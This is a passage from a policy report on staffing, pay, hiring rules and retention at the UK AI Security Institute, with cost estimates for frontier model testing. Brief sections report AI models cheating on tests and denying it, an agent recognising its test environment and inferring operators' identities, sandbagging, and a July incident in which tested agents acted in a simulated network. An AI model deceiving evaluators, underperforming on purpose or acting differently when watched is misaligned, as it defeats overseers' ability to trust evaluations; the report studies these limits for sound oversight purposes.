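- **Time.** The six days between announcement and publication make two weeks seem reasonable for a team with its tests ready. But UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, so one release can need two rounds.
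- **Working weeks.** UK AISI's staff get at least 25 days' leave, eight public holidays, five days for learning and three for volunteering. This leaves about 44 weeks before illness and other breaks, so 40 is fair.

UK AISI expected to fill the model transparency job at its Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates. In the newer pay scale, the middle of Level 4 is £90,000 and the middle of Level 5 is £110,000. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base part of the salary to a pension, which brings the cost per person to about £104,000 at Level 4 or £128,000 at Level 5. Payroll tax and office costs would be extra.

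| Illustrative case | Person-weeks a year | Full-time testers | Pay and pensions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 releases, four risk areas | 384 | about 10 | £1.0m–£1.3m |
| 12 releases, five risk areas | 480 | 12 | £1.2m–£1.5m |
| 24 releases, five risk areas | 960 | 24 | £2.5m–£3.1m |
| 24 releases, five risk areas, two rounds each | 1,920 | 48 | £5.0m–£6.1m |

Computing could cost about as much as the staff. The capture-the-flag suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe has 71 tasks. Five attempts at each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 17.75 billion tokens. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" would add at most 1 billion. At an assumed average price of £2 per million tokens, the cyber tests alone would cost at most £37,500 per model, or £900,000 for 24 models. At £10 per million tokens, the maximum for 24 models would be £4.5 million. The actual cost would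 be lower because a run ends when the model succeeds. UK AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends testing once an estimate is precise enough.

A government that wants answers before a release has to staff for the busy weeks rather than the annual average. Testing one model in four areas at once, with four people in each, takes 16 people. A team of ten would need more than three weeks for the same testing, even if its members could do each other's work, which they mostly cannot. Developers also release models close together. McFadyen and colleagues list two releases in each of November 2025, December 2025 and February 2026.

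The calculation also leaves out most of what an institute does. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about twice as many as the most demanding case in the table requires. Some of the other staff build tests or do research, and security takes up a growing share of the work. After the July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several teams worked on security before it could resume most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). American agencies now expect similar work from evaluators generally. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, securing the monitors themselves, keeping evidence and notifying the government.

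Even so, these are small sums for a rich country. The New York Times reports that the American testing centre was due to receive only about $10 million (roughly £7.5 million) in 2026, which would cover the pay in any of these cases at British rates. The wage bill is probably not the reason a middle power has no testing team.

### How much of this AI agents can do

AI already does part of the work, especially in the middle steps. McFadyen and colleagues used one language model to grade answers on two of their tests, and another automated judge to stop runs in which a model kept submitting the same answer. After the July incident, UK AISI automatically scanned the records of all 122 runs, and experts then analysed them by hand. The same month, its engineers described using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform.

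Large tests would be impossible without this help. Even if only 1% of the 17.75 billion tokens in the cyber suite were new text and the rest were the model rereading its earlier work, an evaluator would have more than a thousand novels' worth of text to read for each model. UK AISI's tool Transect helps staff follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate closely.

The institute has changed its hiring accordingly. Both scientists and engineers on the model transparency team must be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. This suggests that agents are changing testers' work more than replacing testers. An institute that halves the labour in each evaluation might also run twice as many evaluations.

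Some judgements are still hard to hand over to AI agents. Somebody has to decide whether any of the test tasks an agent writes resembles a real threat. An agent can flag a suspicious run, but the agent may come from the same family of models as the one being tested, and those models cheat and deny it. Officials also have to decide how much risk to accept during a test. UK AISI failed to update that judgement before July, and better grading software would not have made it for them.

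If agents did half the work in the simplest case, the government would need five testers instead of ten. It would still want at least one expert in each of the four areas, and preferably two, so that a single resignation did not leave an area uncovered. Automation therefore helps a large institute do more, but does less to reduce the smallest team a government can sensibly run.

### What more staff cannot fix

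Models can recognise tests, a limit on evaluation that hiring cannot remove. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside an isolated test environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much can probably often tell that it is being tested.

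More staff can make tests more realistic and look for signs of deception. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. But no number of testers can prove that a model would behave the same way outside a test. After the July incident, UK AISI had complete records of what the agents did but still could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

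This problem affects some findings much more than others. Mythos Preview showed that it could take over the simulated network by doing so, whatever it believed about the situation. When a model fails a dangerous task or behaves well, the evidence is weaker because the model might have done so on purpose. Governments can therefore trust evaluations more when they reveal a danger than when they find none.

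Missing information about training also limits evaluations. UK AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. They can study how a finished model behaves, but they often have to guess why. For example, they may be unable to tell whether the developer trained it on tasks like those in their tests, or trained it to behave well when tested.

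The gap matters more as risks appear earlier. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that they are now emerging during development, before there is a finished product to test. The institute wants developers to be more open but is not seeking to impose requirements on them. Hiring more testers would not give it access to a company's training records.

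## How the UK AI Security Institute recruited its researchers

When the tech investor Ian Hogarth became chair of what became UK AISI in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State on AI policy. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and by 2026 it had more than 100.

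The institute calls itself the world's largest team working on the risks of advanced AI, so it is the best evidence on whether a government outside the United States can hire the people it needs. Other governments may find hiring harder, since few other capitals have as many AI companies and universities nearby as London does.

### How the team grew

The organisation began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers at the start of February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By late May the team had grown by at least eight. At that rate it would have had just under 50 by December. The team then kept growing at a similar pace, by an average of two to three people a month, until the summer of 2026.

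Hogarth's main measure of success was the team's combined years of "frontier AI experience", which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. For 23 researchers, that averages more than seven years each, which would put the average starting date in 2016, before anyone had built a modern large language model. The institute must have counted machine-learning research in general or included people outside the 23. The figure therefore reflects the team's seniority better than it reflects how many members had built frontier models.

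The institute also bought in skills that its own staff did not yet have. By February 2024 it was working with more than 20 outside organisations, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, which helped build its tests.

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in total, but AISI lists more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper probably mistook the technical count for the total. DSIT (2026), the annual report for 2025–26, also gives just over 100 technical staff. None of these figures is precise enough to show whether the team grew or shrank during 2026. "Technical" is also used loosely, since the specialists AISI appointed in 2025 include a programme manager and an engagement lead, who may not run tests themselves.

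The best budget figure is AISI's own, £66 million a year, because the permanent secretary's statement in the annual report gives the institute's headcount but not its spending. The New York Times mentions £360 million of government money, which is presumably a total for several years, since it would cover about five and a half years at the present rate.

Technical salaries take up a small part of this budget. At the mid-scale cost of £104,000 to £128,000 each, a hundred technical staff would take £10 million to £13 million a year, less than a fifth of the total. Paying each an extra £50,000 would add £5 million. The institute could probably afford that, so its pay scale limits what it can offer researchers more than its budget does.

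### Appointing people by exception

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British government departments to select civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The act also allows the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, to lift this requirement when the needs of the civil service justify it. The resulting time-limited hires are called appointments by exception. Departments made 6,977 of them in 2023–24, about 7% of all civil service appointments, according to the Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024).

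Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, usually for up to two years. But they need the Commission's permission in advance for anyone at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, which includes most directors, and for anyone in a lower grade who earns at least the minimum for that band. The second condition matters a great deal to an AI institute because a research engineer who manages nobody may earn enough to need the same permission as a director.

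AISI would therefore have had to apply separately for many of its engineers. It took the problem to the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted class approvals. A class approval is advance permission to make several appointments by exception within set conditions, before the department has identified the individuals. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the pilot worked:

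1. DSIT made a business case. It argued that the team had to start work urgently and that the roles needed AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of people. It set conditions on the type of role and the method of recruitment, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews.
3. AISI found candidates, interviewed them and appointed the ones it wanted without asking the Commission about each person.
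4. AISI reported its appointments, and the Commission checked that they met the conditions. The Commission publishes the appointments at Pay Band 2 and above.
5. As the Commission gained confidence in the process, it raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 AISI appointments, all for 24 months, that departments reported between April and October 2025. Most were engineers and researchers, but they also include the heads of testing and alignment and a chief information security officer. The list leaves out anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality, so the total may be higher.

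Fifteen appointments in about seven months is roughly two a month, and the whole technical team was growing by only two or three a month, net of departures. Exceptions therefore look like an ordinary way into the institute, at least for its better-paid staff. More junior people also joined this way. In July and August 2024, DSIT appointed 16 people by exception, most of them in middle grades. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request describes this number as typical and says that many recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute.

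All 15 published AISI appointments are classed as temporary, a category that requires the job to be urgent or short-term. A separate category for highly specialist skills seems a better fit, and the Commission does not explain the choice. One possible reason is that departments can later make suitable temporary appointees permanent, under a rule that does not cover people appointed for their specialist skills.

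Open competition exists partly to stop ministers from giving government jobs to their friends, so appointments made without it deserve some suspicion. The Commission's 2024 review, which followed public interest in several appointments, found that some departments had asked for the two-year maximum without explaining why they could not run a competition sooner. AISI's 15 appointments all ran for two years. However, the review covered only exceptions that departments approve themselves, and the Commission had set the conditions for AISI's appointments directly.

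AISI also advertises technical jobs publicly and puts applicants through several rounds of tests, so many of its recruits have competed for their jobs. It has more freedom than other departments in how it runs the competition. A government that copied the exceptions without the adverts and interviews could easily fill an institute with people its founders already knew.

### The one-week standard

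According to the Civil Service Commission, leading AI specialists expect to go from application to onboarding in about a week. This is hard to take literally, because most employed people must work a notice period. The week may instead be the time from a first conversation to an offer.

AISI's own hiring process probably takes longer than a week. It asks technical applicants for a CV and a short written statement, then gives them one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, including one with its leaders. Successful candidates need a criminal record check and basic security screening before they can start. The two red-team vacancies that AISI advertised in September 2026 also had a fixed closing date, so early applicants may have had to wait.

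Class approvals save the time that the Commission would need to consider each person, but they do not shorten the interviews, which the approvals require. The Commission's account does not compare hiring times before and after the pilot, so it is unclear how close AISI has come to the one-week standard. AISI seems to have moved fast enough for the people it hired, but these figures would not include candidates it lost while they waited.

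Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that other civil service practices, such as name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, can also make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. In a small research field, published work is often the best evidence of an applicant's ability, and recruiters cannot look it up without the applicant's name.

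Security vetting is a more serious obstacle for foreigners. AISI's non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules, but it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. However, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone who moves to London for a 24-month appointment would therefore qualify for the lower levels around when the appointment ends.

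Foreign engineers can do a lot of useful work in jobs that don't require this vetting. However, one of the government's original reasons for testing models itself was that some tests depend on secret knowledge. Wallich says the vetting rules can stop experts without a long history in the UK from contributing in classified settings. The institute may have to divide such work between foreigners who understand the models and British staff who are allowed to see the intelligence.

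### What the institute pays

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Each salary combines a base set by the level of the post with a "technical allowance" that staff can spend as they like. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. The allowance lets the institute pay an engineer far more than the base rate without raising that rate.

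The split also makes the pension less generous than it looks, because AISI's 28.97% contribution does not apply to the allowance. For someone on £145,000, AISI contributes about £21,600, or 15% of total pay, for a total package of roughly £166,600.

The New York Times reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and converts £145,000 to about $195,000. It doesn't give the packages' exact values or the number of years they covered. A multimillion-dollar package is worth at least $2 million, and companies often spread large awards over several years, as in Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years.

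| Lab package | Lab pay per year | Multiple of AISI's £145,000 | Multiple with AISI's pension included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million for one year | $2 million | about 10 | about 9 |
| $2 million over four years | $500,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Meta's reported $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | about 320 | about 280 |

The middle row is probably closest to the choice an experienced engineer faces, and the Meta offer is irrelevant to almost everyone. If a lab offers no more than two or three times what a government can, the government has some chance of persuading people with other benefits. If the lab offers ten times as much, the government can hire only people who care very little about money or already have enough.

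People who come from universities, however, may be getting a pay rise. The lowest level on the institute's pay scale, £65,000 to £75,000, is well above what most British postdoctoral researchers earn.

Departments can also get around their pay limits by borrowing staff. The Commission's review describes an unnamed department that needed an engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. It could not match industry salaries, so it appointed someone on secondment (a temporary loan from another employer).

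### Why people accepted

Researchers who took these jobs mostly say they wanted to influence what governments do about AI. Geoffrey Irving, the most senior technical recruit, led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024. He gives two reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so one more would make a bigger difference there than in a lab.

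Irving had consulted many people about the decision, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He was also relieved to leave, because safety work inside a lab can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He thought this tradeoff was often worth it but was uncomfortable with it, and a competing salary offer does little to address that concern.

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at AISI, argues in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that if governments become willing to regulate AI firmly, they will need people who know which rules would work. If they don't, he says, the institute can still put pressure on labs by showing that their safeguards fail. He adds that most senior staff could be working at frontier labs and have chosen not to, so they have little reason to please the labs. He accepts that some junior staff may hope for a lab job later. For them, the institute could be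 attractive as a first step in a career.

The institute emphasises access in its adverts, offering early use of several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to publish and to follow research ideas without pressure to build a product. Staff at a lab see only their own company's unreleased models, and university researchers usually see none.

Some staff told The New York Times that they saw the job as a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service, which fits the 24-month appointments. A researcher who gives up $500,000 a year for $195,000 loses about $610,000 over two years. Some well-paid people can afford that, but the loss over a whole career would be many times larger. The two-year limit exists to protect open competition, but it may also make the institute's offer easier to accept.

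All of this evidence comes from people who joined AISI, and much of it comes from recruitment material. Irving ended his essay by inviting readers to apply, and Bloom was advertising jobs on his team. Irving's later *Reflections on AISI*, written as he moved to an advisory role, also encourages candidates for research director to get in touch and again stresses access to senior decision-makers. He had much less reason to flatter the institute by then, so his continued enthusiasm is somewhat more credible. But nobody has published a survey of the people who turned AISI down, and they would be the best source on whether pay, vetting or the move to London matters most.

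### Were they recruited back from US labs?

The institute's best-documented recruits do not clearly fit the common account that Britain recruited its researchers back from American labs. That account suggests they were British people who went abroad to work for US companies and then came home.

Irving comes closest to the popular account, because he worked at three frontier labs. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography, lists a doctorate from Stanford and jobs at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. But DeepMind is headquartered in London, so he probably moved from one London office to another. If so, his move into the civil service did not reverse any emigration.

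Jade Leung left the US lab OpenAI, where she led the governance team, to join the British government in October 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer the following year and held the post until September 2026, when she became part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her official biographies do not make clear where she lived while she worked for OpenAI, or whether she returned to Britain to join the institute.

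Chris Summerfield was a professor at Oxford when the institute recruited him as a research director. He also knew the industry, having worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Yarin Gal, another research director, was also an academic. So was David Krueger, who helped set up the organisation for about six months and then returned to university work.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, is an American who studied at Harvard. He was 25 in May 2026. He chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco, so he is a good example of a middle power attracting talent from the United States. But he was not returning to Britain, and the institute did not hire him away from a lab.

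Others came from within the British government. Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, before he became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after advising DSIT and its predecessor for two years, which means he started before the institute existed.

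| Recruit | Came from | Type of recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that | US-owned lab, probably in London |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | US lab, place of work unclear |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Academic already in the UK |
| Yarin Gal | University | Academic |
| David Krueger | University | Academic, for about six months |
| Xander Davies | Harvard | Foreign recruit with no known lab job |
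| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | British public servant |

Two of the seven came directly from frontier labs, three from universities, one from an intelligence agency and one from the United States after university. Most were not "recruited back", and none is a confirmed returner, though Irving or Leung might count as one on a loose definition. Nationality is hard to check because official profiles seldom give it.

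The table may not represent the other hundred or so staff. It consists of leaders and people whom journalists chose to interview, and governments like to publicise recruits from famous companies. AISI's adverts mention colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind but don't give a number. The Commission's list would be a fairer sample because it names 15 people without regard to fame. It gives their new job titles but not their previous employers, which someone could look up in an afternoon.

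Not every appointment went ahead as announced. In October 2023 the organisation named Rumman Chowdhury as a research director, but by February 2024 she and the organisation had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could continue with other projects.

The mix suggests that institutes in other countries can find good leaders without bringing emigrants home. They can hire from nearby universities and their countries' security agencies, then add a few people who know how labs work. But many countries have no frontier lab nearby from which to hire even those few.

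### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco to get closer to the labs' workforce, work more closely with the US government, and recruit people on both sides of the Atlantic. Hogarth told readers that jobs there would open soon.

Two years later, the AI Security Institute's recruitment showed little sign of the planned San Francisco office. In October 2026 its job board listed eight openings, all in London. The institute's careers page lists government offices in six other places where staff may be able to work, including Darlington and Cardiff, but not San Francisco. The office may have opened and closed, or the institute may have dropped the plan before hiring anyone there.

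A San Francisco office might have attracted engineers who would work for the British government but not move to London, such as those with a partner and children in California. However, the institute would have offered at most $195,000 in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and its staff could have changed employers without moving house. Few of them would have lived in the UK long enough for security vetting. An office there might still be useful for dealing with companies, which requires only a handful of people.

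### Training and fellowships

The institute can also hire people before they become expensive to hire. Its September adverts are open to junior as well as senior applicants, and staff get money for courses and conferences.

The AI Security Institute's teams look for different evidence of ability. The misuse group wanted people with peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The institute's *Control Red Team* advert, from the same month, describes a first-author paper or a computer science degree as welcome but not necessary. It lists participation in an AI safety fellowship as one form of evidence that someone can do the work.

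These fellowships give people a few months of supervised research, often after a degree in another subject or a job in software. One example is the Astra Fellowship, which the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, is relaunching under Wallich's management. Wallich describes it as a way to ease hiring bottlenecks. The main benefit for employers is that a mentor who has watched someone work for several months can tell whether they can run a good experiment on a language model, which is hard to judge from a CV.

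No one has published a count of how many AISI staff came through fellowships, so it is hard to say how much the institute depends on them. Its competitors can also recruit from these programmes, and a fellowship based in the United States may help the labs as much as it helps governments. A middle power that wants a reliable supply of testers would do better to pay for fellowships at home that come with a job offer.

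While he was at AISI, Wallich and a colleague also developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, four times the number of people on the technical team. A short course can help officials talk with developers, but it can't prepare them to run tests.

AISI also has more than £15 million for research grants, which can support academics who don't want to join the civil service. The institute gets their findings and keeps a pool of possible recruits in universities. But grant holders usually have no access to unreleased models and can't put other work aside immediately when a developer offers one for testing.

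### What other countries could copy

The hiring rules are the easiest part to copy. Most rich countries have some form of merit-based recruitment for civil servants, and many will have the same problem that engineers' pay is high enough to trigger the approval process for senior officials. A regulator could agree the conditions once and check afterwards that the institute had met them, as Britain did under an existing 2010 law. Technical allowances are also easy to copy if the finance ministry accepts that a 28-year-old engineer may earn more than the official who manages the team.

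Opening technical posts to foreigners may be harder politically, but it costs little. The institute could not have hired Davies without doing so. Other countries should probably review their vetting rules at the same time, so that foreign recruits do not spend their whole appointment waiting to become eligible for clearance.

Any government can back an institute from the top, but that support is difficult to sustain. The UK institute began with a meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its job adverts still promise direct lines to the prime minister's office. This support helped the institute get money and flexible rules quickly, and it made the promise of influence believable to recruits. A small unit three levels down in a communications ministry could have the same pay scale and still struggle to attract someone like Irving.

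The advantages of being in London are much harder to copy. DeepMind has trained and attracted researchers in the city for more than a decade, and Oxford is about an hour away by train. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of think tanks and AI assurance companies in the UK that employs about 12,500 people. Someone who leaves the institute can therefore find another interesting job without moving, which makes a two-year appointment less risky. But part of this cluster formed around the institute and the 2023 summit, so another country might develop a smaller version by creating its own institute.

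Being early also helped, because in 2023 researchers who wanted to do this work for a government had very few places to go. The first team to recruit several respected people then found it easier to recruit more. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted the taskforce would ever get someone like Irving. Once Irving agreed to join, Hogarth used his name in the next appeal for applicants.

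Early access to models probably has a similar effect. Developers are more willing to share models with an institute that has good staff, and the chance to test unreleased models attracts good staff. The UK was the only country besides the United States whose government testers received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A new institute elsewhere would start with neither staff nor access, so it would have to recruit people before it could promise them unreleased models to test. Its staff could do useful work on open-weight models in the meantime.

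The supply of people willing to take these jobs may also be limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. If each wanted 100 technical staff, they would need 1,000 people who can test frontier models and will accept much less than a lab would pay. The UK is looking for the same people and will sponsor their visas. When a Canadian or Australian researcher moves to London to join the British institute, it becomes harder for the institute at home to hire a team.

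## Keeping specialists and managing conflicts of interest

The number of specialists an institute must hire each year to stay the same size is roughly its headcount divided by the average stay in years. If it has 100 specialists who stay for two years on average, it needs about 50 new ones every year.

The institute also loses working time whenever someone leaves. Suppose a post stays empty for three months and the new person takes another three to become useful. If each person stays two years, the institute loses six months of work in that post out of every 27.

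| Average stay | Replacements a year for 100 staff | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 40% |
| 2 years | 50 | 22% |
| 4 years | 25 | 12% |

Under these assumptions, an institute that raised the average stay from two years to four would gain about 13% more working time without adding a post. It would still want some turnover, though, because recruits from labs bring recent knowledge of how labs work, and that knowledge goes out of date.

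Good hiring does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Everyone who accepts a 24-month appointment knows when they will need another job. The pay gap also widens during those two years, because testing several companies' unreleased models makes a researcher worth far more to a lab, while the institute's pay scale hardly moves. Testers also work directly with the labs, so a lab that wants to hire one already knows how good they are.

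### Who has left the UK institute

UK AISI replaced or lost most of its top team in about a year. In 2025, the government promoted Oliver Ilott, the founding director, and Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ as interim director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The other changes came in 2026.

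| Leader | Post at UK AISI | Left the post | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | 2025 | Head of AI at DSIT, then of the government's AI Taskforce |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | Founder of a research non-profit in Berkeley, and adviser to UK AISI |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | September 2026 | Vice-chair of UK AISI, adviser to the Taskforce, part-time fellow at Stanford |

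None of the four went to a frontier lab, and none gave pay as the reason. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons, and the Cabinet Office attributed Leung's change to personal circumstances. A higher salary might not have kept either of them, though people seldom give all their reasons in public. The planned San Francisco office might have kept Irving. Ilott was still in government in August 2026, when he took over the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

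In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two equal co-leaders to run about 200 staff. *Director AISI* offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, and *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000. Despite the higher salary, the government expected the chief research officer to stay for only one year, compared with at least three for the director, though neither expectation is binding.

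Henry de Zoete, a start-up founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reported that Nate Burnikell would join as chief strategy officer, but mentioned no chief research officer. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had worked on safety in the taskforce that became the institute, and later ran its research unit. He and de Zoete signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors at the end of November. The institute kept people who knew how it worked, but within months it lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer.

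There is less information about departures below senior level. Tomek Korbak worked at the institute on controlling AI agents and on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He now monitors agents for misbehaviour at OpenAI, according to *Tomek Korbak*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He had worked at Anthropic earlier, so he has inside experience of at least two labs and a government institute. MATS also lists a former member of the institute's control team who is now on OpenAI's alignment team.

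The largest known group left for Resolution, a charity first called Sequent. Irving founded it with two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and researchers from another non-profit. More people from the alignment team have joined since. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, much of it for computing. Its founders admit that recruiting the same people as everyone else may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. However, some of them work from London, and an independent group can still publish research that governments use.

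In total, at least five researchers have moved to OpenAI or Resolution, out of a technical team of just over 100. The true number could be several times higher. The two-year average stay used in the calculation above is an assumption, because there are no public figures for the institute's annual turnover, how long its staff stay on average or the share of leavers who join labs.

US CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

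### Pay and levies in finance

Financial regulators have competed with a rich industry for much longer. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) uses almost a century of data to compare finance workers' pay with that of similarly educated people elsewhere. The two groups earned about the same until 1990. By 2006 finance workers earned about 50% more on average, and top finance executives about 250% more. The 2009 working paper concluded that regulators could not have attracted and kept highly skilled financial workers at such a pay disadvantage, and suggested this as an explanation for regulatory failures.

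Their data show the pay gap but not whether it caused any particular failure. The gap should still worry AI institutes. A lab offer of $500,000 a year is about 160% more than UK AISI's top ordinary salary.

The US has tried paying regulators more. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress freed the federal bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. It did not extend similar treatment to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, until 2002. According to the US General Accounting Office, about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Departures fell after the reform, but the dot-com boom had also ended, so private employers were offering fewer good jobs. The SEC's experience suggests that higher pay helps retain staff, but doesn't show by how much.

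British financial supervisors get their money from the firms they supervise. Each year the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimates its costs, consults the industry and divides the bill between groups of firms in similar lines of business. Within a group, larger firms pay more, with size measured by figures such as income or deposits. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, raises its own levy in a similar way. Payment is compulsory, so a bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding money. The FCA must pass fines to the Treasury after deducting enforcement costs, so it has little financial incentive to fine firms.

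A levy could easily pay for an AI institute. Six developers sharing UK AISI's £66 million budget equally would pay £11 million each, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on AI. But a levy alone would not change the institute's pay scale. The FCA can pay more because it is a company outside the civil service and sets its own salaries. An AI regulator would need the same freedom, and a law to impose the levy. Voluntary contributions would be worse than the present arrangement, since a developer could stop paying after a critical report.

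### Two theories of the revolving door

Staff who leave a regulator often join firms it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. One theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. A rival theory is that firms hire former officials for their expertise, which gives ambitious officials a reason to become skilled and be seen as strict.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) tested these theories in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They used a large number of public CVs from people who had worked for federal and state bank regulators to compare job changes with banking conditions and with regulators' formal actions against banks. More officials left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that strict rules make people who understand them more valuable. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more officials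 should have left when enforcement was weak.

The same study found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector during booms, and that tenures had shortened over time, especially among better-educated staff. Some of these regulators had been free to raise pay since 1989, so pay reform had not ended the problem. AI institutes are now trying to keep staff during a very large boom, and a slump might improve retention more than any change the institutes could make.

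*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, 2017) tracked US financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. The firms became less risky soon after the hires, by both market and balance-sheet measures, and their share prices rose when they announced them. This also favours the expertise theory, although a firm that has already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator for that reason.

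Neither study observed whether a particular official had been lenient towards a particular future employer. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) came closer in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, which follows the careers of 336 SEC lawyers. Overall, career prospects were associated with tougher enforcement, but the study found some signs of favouritism among lawyers based in Washington.

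Evidence from outside finance is less reassuring. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, whose decisions on individual applications are all on record. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also generous to other potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring, and the extra patents were of lower quality.

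*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) provides some of the best causal evidence. US federal officials whose salary exceeds a threshold face restrictions on contacting their old agency for a year after they leave. Payroll records showed an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. In the agencies with the most power and the richest industries, about a third of regulators seemed to accept lower pay to avoid the restrictions. These regulators also issued fewer rules, and the rules they did issue cost industry less.

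The studies suggest that the prospect of a future job can make officials either stricter or more lenient, depending on what future employers can see and value. For AI testers, the effect probably varies by task. A red-teamer who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has demonstrated a skill that labs want, so the hope of a lab job should make red-teaming more aggressive. A person who decides how bluntly to describe the result to ministers, or whether to publish it, gains much less from being harsh. Poor elicitation is also hard for outsiders to detect, so a tester could go easy on a model by stopping early. A second team that repeats a sample of tests would reduce this risk, but it would need more of the same scarce specialists.

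### Shares, friends and future jobs

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The New York Times reported that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in early 2023 and might soon value it at $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive". The sale removed his clearest conflict of interest, but few people would give up so much to work for a government.

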